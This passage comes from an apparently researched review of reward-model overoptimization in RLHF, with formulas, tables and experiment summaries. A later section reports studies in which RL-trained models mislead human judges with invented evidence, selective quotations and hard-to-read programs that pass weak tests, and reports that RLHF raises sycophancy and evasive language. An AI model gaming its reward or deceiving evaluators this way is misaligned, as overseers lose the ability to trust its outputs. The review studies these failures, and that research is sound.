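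The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of against KL divergence.

The size of the reward model had a strong effect. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true quality held up for longer. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. All the reward models in this comparison learned from the same 90,000 pairs, so selection can't explain the differences between them. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance.

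### Why random errors can't cause the fall

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of a response with a given score is then

average quality + (score − average score) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative. Noise alone can therefore make the reward model overestimate quality, but true quality still rises with the score. Since the gold score fell in the experiments, something other than noise must have contributed.

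The same conclusion holds for training with a KL penalty of strength β. If the score is quality plus independent noise, the optimal policy's factor of e^(score/β) splits into e^(quality/β) and e^(noise/β), which act separately. True quality then has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on it directly with the same β. The noise adds KL divergence without making the responses worse.

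Gao and colleagues attribute the slower initial gains in true quality to noise, and most of the β term to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution. This is their interpretation of the curves, because they didn't separately measure the reward model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar responses.

Their formula also gives a rough prediction for relabeling. If developers collect new labels in each of k rounds, every round covers an equal distance, and the coefficients stay the same, the final true score is

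d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

New labels add β · d · log k but don't change the α term, so they don't remove the effect of noise. At a fixed distance, the second round adds 0.69 · β · d and the fourth only 0.29 · β · d. This decline roughly fits the flattening after three rounds in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, although their most robust runs restarted the policy each time, so the distances didn't accumulate across rounds as the formula assumes.

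### Extreme errors, and errors that depend on quality

The argument about KL penalties fails if the noise is heavy-tailed, because the average of e^(noise/β) is then infinite. Noise is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such noise, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality.

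Suppose the chance of an error above x points is 1/x³, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000 points. A new policy that produces such responses once in 1,000 attempts raises its average score by about 1.5 points, with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it instead produces responses with errors above a million points once in a million attempts, it gains the same 1.5 points with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.013 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.16 points.

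Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary text from a chat model were close to normally distributed. Scores for random tokens were also close to normal for the smaller model and ambiguous for the larger one. The researchers then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. Nothing in these tests suggests that extreme errors caused the declines researchers have measured, though a stronger search might find worse cases, and the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails.

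Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Since real policies do get worse, they conclude that errors must depend on quality, meaning that the responses a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad in ways it can't detect.

Selection can produce this dependence. In the one-feature example, the linear reward model overrates a response by t²/4, so its largest errors occur where detail has already become harmful. But dependence can also arise among familiar responses. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows N(0,1) and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Scores have random errors of variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise.

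Choosing responses that score at least 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to about 0.32, because almost every response that passes is a mediocre one with a lucky score. (As the threshold keeps rising, the average climbs back toward 1 and never rises without limit, though Kwa and colleagues state that it goes to zero.) A fall in true quality therefore doesn't prove a selection problem, since every response here comes from within the old policy's distribution and a reward model could have this flaw however many labels it learned from.

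### Errors that do no harm

Some scoring errors on unfamiliar responses do little harm during training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified policy trained by gradually raising its average score. They found that if a response's mistaken score is below the policy's current average, training generally doesn't make that response more common. They also found that if the policy almost never writes a response at the start, a mistake in its score has little effect for a limited time.

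The limit on training time matters because the bound weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose the features have length 1 and the errors are at most 2 points. After one unit of training time, errors on responses with a combined starting probability below about one in 2 million can shift at most 1% of the policy's output. After two units, that threshold drops to one in 50 billion. In an earlier example, a response that the old policy wrote once in 100,000 attempts made up 18% of the new policy's output, but that calculation assumed training continues to the optimum. With shorter training, the policy may never find such a response.

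An error in the reward model can help the policy learn. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with one excellent response worth 1 point, one mediocre response worth 0.8, and many bad ones worth −1. The policy initially produced the mediocre response more often than the excellent one. With correct scores, it learned to write the mediocre response almost every time and then stalled. When the reward model wrongly gave that response −1, the policy learned to write the excellent one directly.

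### Counting the excess errors

A rough estimate of selection's share can start from how often reward models misrank pairs. In the first run by Dai and colleagues, the reward model disagreed with the gold model on 24.1% of pairs with supported responses and 41.9% of pairs with unsupported ones. If familiarity were the only difference between the two groups, unfamiliarity would account for the extra 17.8 points, or 43% of the errors on unsupported responses.

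The table shows the same calculation for the other runs and for the reward model that Nie and colleagues trained at Meta on labels up to September 2024. For the Meta model, the familiar pairs are from the September batch and the unfamiliar ones are from November.

| Comparison | Errors on familiar pairs | Errors on unfamiliar pairs | Excess share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, first run | 24.1% | 41.9% | 43% |
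| Dai and colleagues, second run | 28.4% | 37.8% | 25% |
| Dai and colleagues, third run | 25.2% | 41.0% | 39% |
| Meta, static chats | 27.5% | 44.2% | 38% |
| Meta, interactive chats | 39.2% | 50.0% | 22% |

The last row shows a weakness of this measure. On November's interactive chats, the September model did no better than chance, yet the excess share is only 22%. Guessing produces a 50% error rate, and the model already gets 39.2% of familiar pairs wrong, so its error rate has little room to rise. With an error rate of 24.1% on familiar pairs, the excess share can't exceed 52% unless the model does worse than chance.

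Inconsistent labels also lower the figure because they count as errors in both columns. If 20% of Meta's labels were wrong at random, the September model's real error rate on static chats would be 12.5% in its own batch and 40.3% in November's. The excess share would then be 69% instead of 38%.

The shares apply only to unfamiliar pairs. In the first run by Dai and colleagues, unfamiliarity would account for 27% of all the new policy's ranking errors if half of its responses were unsupported. The calculation also treats every difference between the two columns as an effect of unfamiliarity, though some of it may come from longer responses, closer pairs or changes in the product.

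### From ranking errors to lost quality

Even a perfect count of ranking errors wouldn't give selection's share of the lost reward. In the one-feature example, a policy with an average detail of 2 has the highest possible true reward, yet the reward model gets 50% of that policy's pairs wrong, compared with 0.2% of the old policy's. Nearly all of these errors are excess errors, but true reward hasn't fallen yet and will fall only if training continues.

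A modest drop in accuracy can also hide a large change. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out how ranking accuracy relates to overoptimization when the only problem is independent, normally distributed noise. They solved the equation numerically, but it simplifies to

true gain per point of score = sin²(π · (accuracy − ½)).

Each extra point of score brings 0.53 points of true quality at 75.9% accuracy, but only 0.06 at 58.1%. The gain in true quality falls by almost nine-tenths when accuracy falls by less than a quarter.

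They also trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes behaved very differently. Independent noise can't explain why true quality hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every reward model with another.

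Shang and colleagues found an even weaker relationship when they trained four small language models against 13 existing reward models. The rank correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to their theory usually made accuracy a somewhat better predictor. Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to generate did not consistently do so, so errors on rare responses are probably not the main reason that accuracy predicts the gain so poorly.

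### Changing the labels, the policy or the weights

Experiments that try to remove the selection problem are better evidence than error counts, because they measure what happens to the policy. Each of them also changed something else:

| Change | Result | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues labeled the latest policy's responses instead of the original policy's | The collapse beyond 200 nats disappeared, but some overoptimization remained | The later pairs may have differed more in quality |
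| Dai and colleagues penalized tokens that the labeled data didn't support | The gold score rose throughout training | Responses also stayed moderate in length |
| Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling reweighted the old comparisons | The policy beat ordinary PPO | The weights were almost equal, and the KL reference moved |

The relabeling experiment comes closest to measuring selection's share as defined, and it suggests that selection caused most of the collapse at large distances. The results from penalizing unsupported tokens support the same conclusion. The reweighting experiment provides almost no evidence about selection.

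None of these results rules out limited capacity as a cause. Wolf and colleagues also found that reward models with 160 million parameters consistently gave better results than those with 70 million. Gao and colleagues likewise got better results with larger reward models.

Overoptimization can't be divided into separate shares for selection and limited capacity that add up to 100%. In the one-feature example, either adding t² to the reward model or refitting the straight line to the policy's current responses throughout training would prevent the whole fall in true quality. Selection therefore explains all of the decline by the fresh-label definition, and limited capacity explains all of it by the same reasoning. A developer can choose whichever remedy takes fewer resources.

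### When the labels are wrong

A gold reward model's scores are correct by definition, so experiments that use one leave out labelers' mistakes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. New labels from the same people wouldn't have fixed this, so experiments with gold models may overstate how much of overoptimization selection explains in real use.

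The best-known evidence for this problem comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The table compares their judgments of the models' outputs from before and after training.

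| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely increased the share of correct outputs. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a task-specific reward model. Some of the trained models' answers contained invented evidence or selective quotations. Some of their programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

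The programming task is the clearest counterexample to an explanation based on selection. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people who checked programs usually wrote a few simple tests. The rule scores every program exactly, even unfamiliar ones. It wasn't learned from labeled samples, so fresh labels from the same rule would have changed nothing.

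In the question-answering results, people judged the policy's answers less accurately than chance after it was trained with the task-specific reward model. If labelers also become less reliable as the policy changes, labels on its latest responses may be worse than the old labels.

However, this evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. The bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After correcting them in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They object to using this experiment to measure how strong the effect is, but they don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

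Other recent work supports the general concern but doesn't measure how much of overoptimization the selection explains. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the proportion of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 10% and empty rhetoric by about 6%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) connects bias in preference data to bias in the learned reward, and then to changes in the policy's behavior. In both studies, the policy learns what its judges reward, which is a different failure from a reward model misjudging unfamiliar text.

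### How often labels are wrong

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between chatbot responses, gives some idea of how common wrong labels are. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs to be mislabeled, compared with 31.5% of 450 pairs that the researchers' method had flagged as suspicious. Two other language models rechecked the pairs, but the models may share preferences that people don't have, so some of the supposed mistakes are probably real differences in taste.

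People may also have no firm preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in one dataset. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. People might overlook a swap even if they had a mild preference, so fewer than 91% of the original choices may have been arbitrary.

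The effect of labeling mistakes on a policy depends on whether they are random or consistent. Suppose people would choose response a over b 90% of the time, but 20% of the labels are reversed at random. Response a then wins 74% of the comparisons. With enough data, the reward model still ranks a higher, but the gap between their rewards shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.05. Random mistakes mainly make labels less informative. Consistent mistakes, such as a preference for confident wrong answers, cause the reward model to rank responses in the wrong order, and training then makes the worse ones more common.

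Very heavy random label noise can still produce the milder form of overoptimization, where true quality stalls. Wu trained reward models on corrupted labels and used them for best-of-n selection. At 50% corruption, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, but the reward model's scores kept rising with n. If corrupting a label means reversing it, this result is expected, because reversing half the labels at random removes all the information in them. Fresh labels with the same corruption would be just as useless, so selection bias did not contribute to this failure.

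### What selection probably explains

The importance of each cause changes during training. Early on, while true quality is still rising, noise in the scores probably explains most of the gap between the reward model's scores and true quality. New labels reduce that gap mainly by adding more data. Later, when true quality falls, selection combined with limited capacity is the most likely cause of more than half of the fall in experiments with a gold reward model. Independent noise can't cause this fall. Heavy-tailed errors rank last among the causes because the reward models researchers have tested show little sign of them.

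With human labelers, how much selection explains depends on how well people can judge the responses. At Meta, labelers only had to choose the more engaging reply, and training on new labels restored most of the lost accuracy. Selection could explain most of the overoptimization in such cases. When people have only a few minutes to check a difficult program or a claim about a long document, their mistakes may matter more, and selection could explain little or none of it. No experiment with human labelers has yet separated the two causes by comparing old labels, new labels and carefully checked labels on the same policy.
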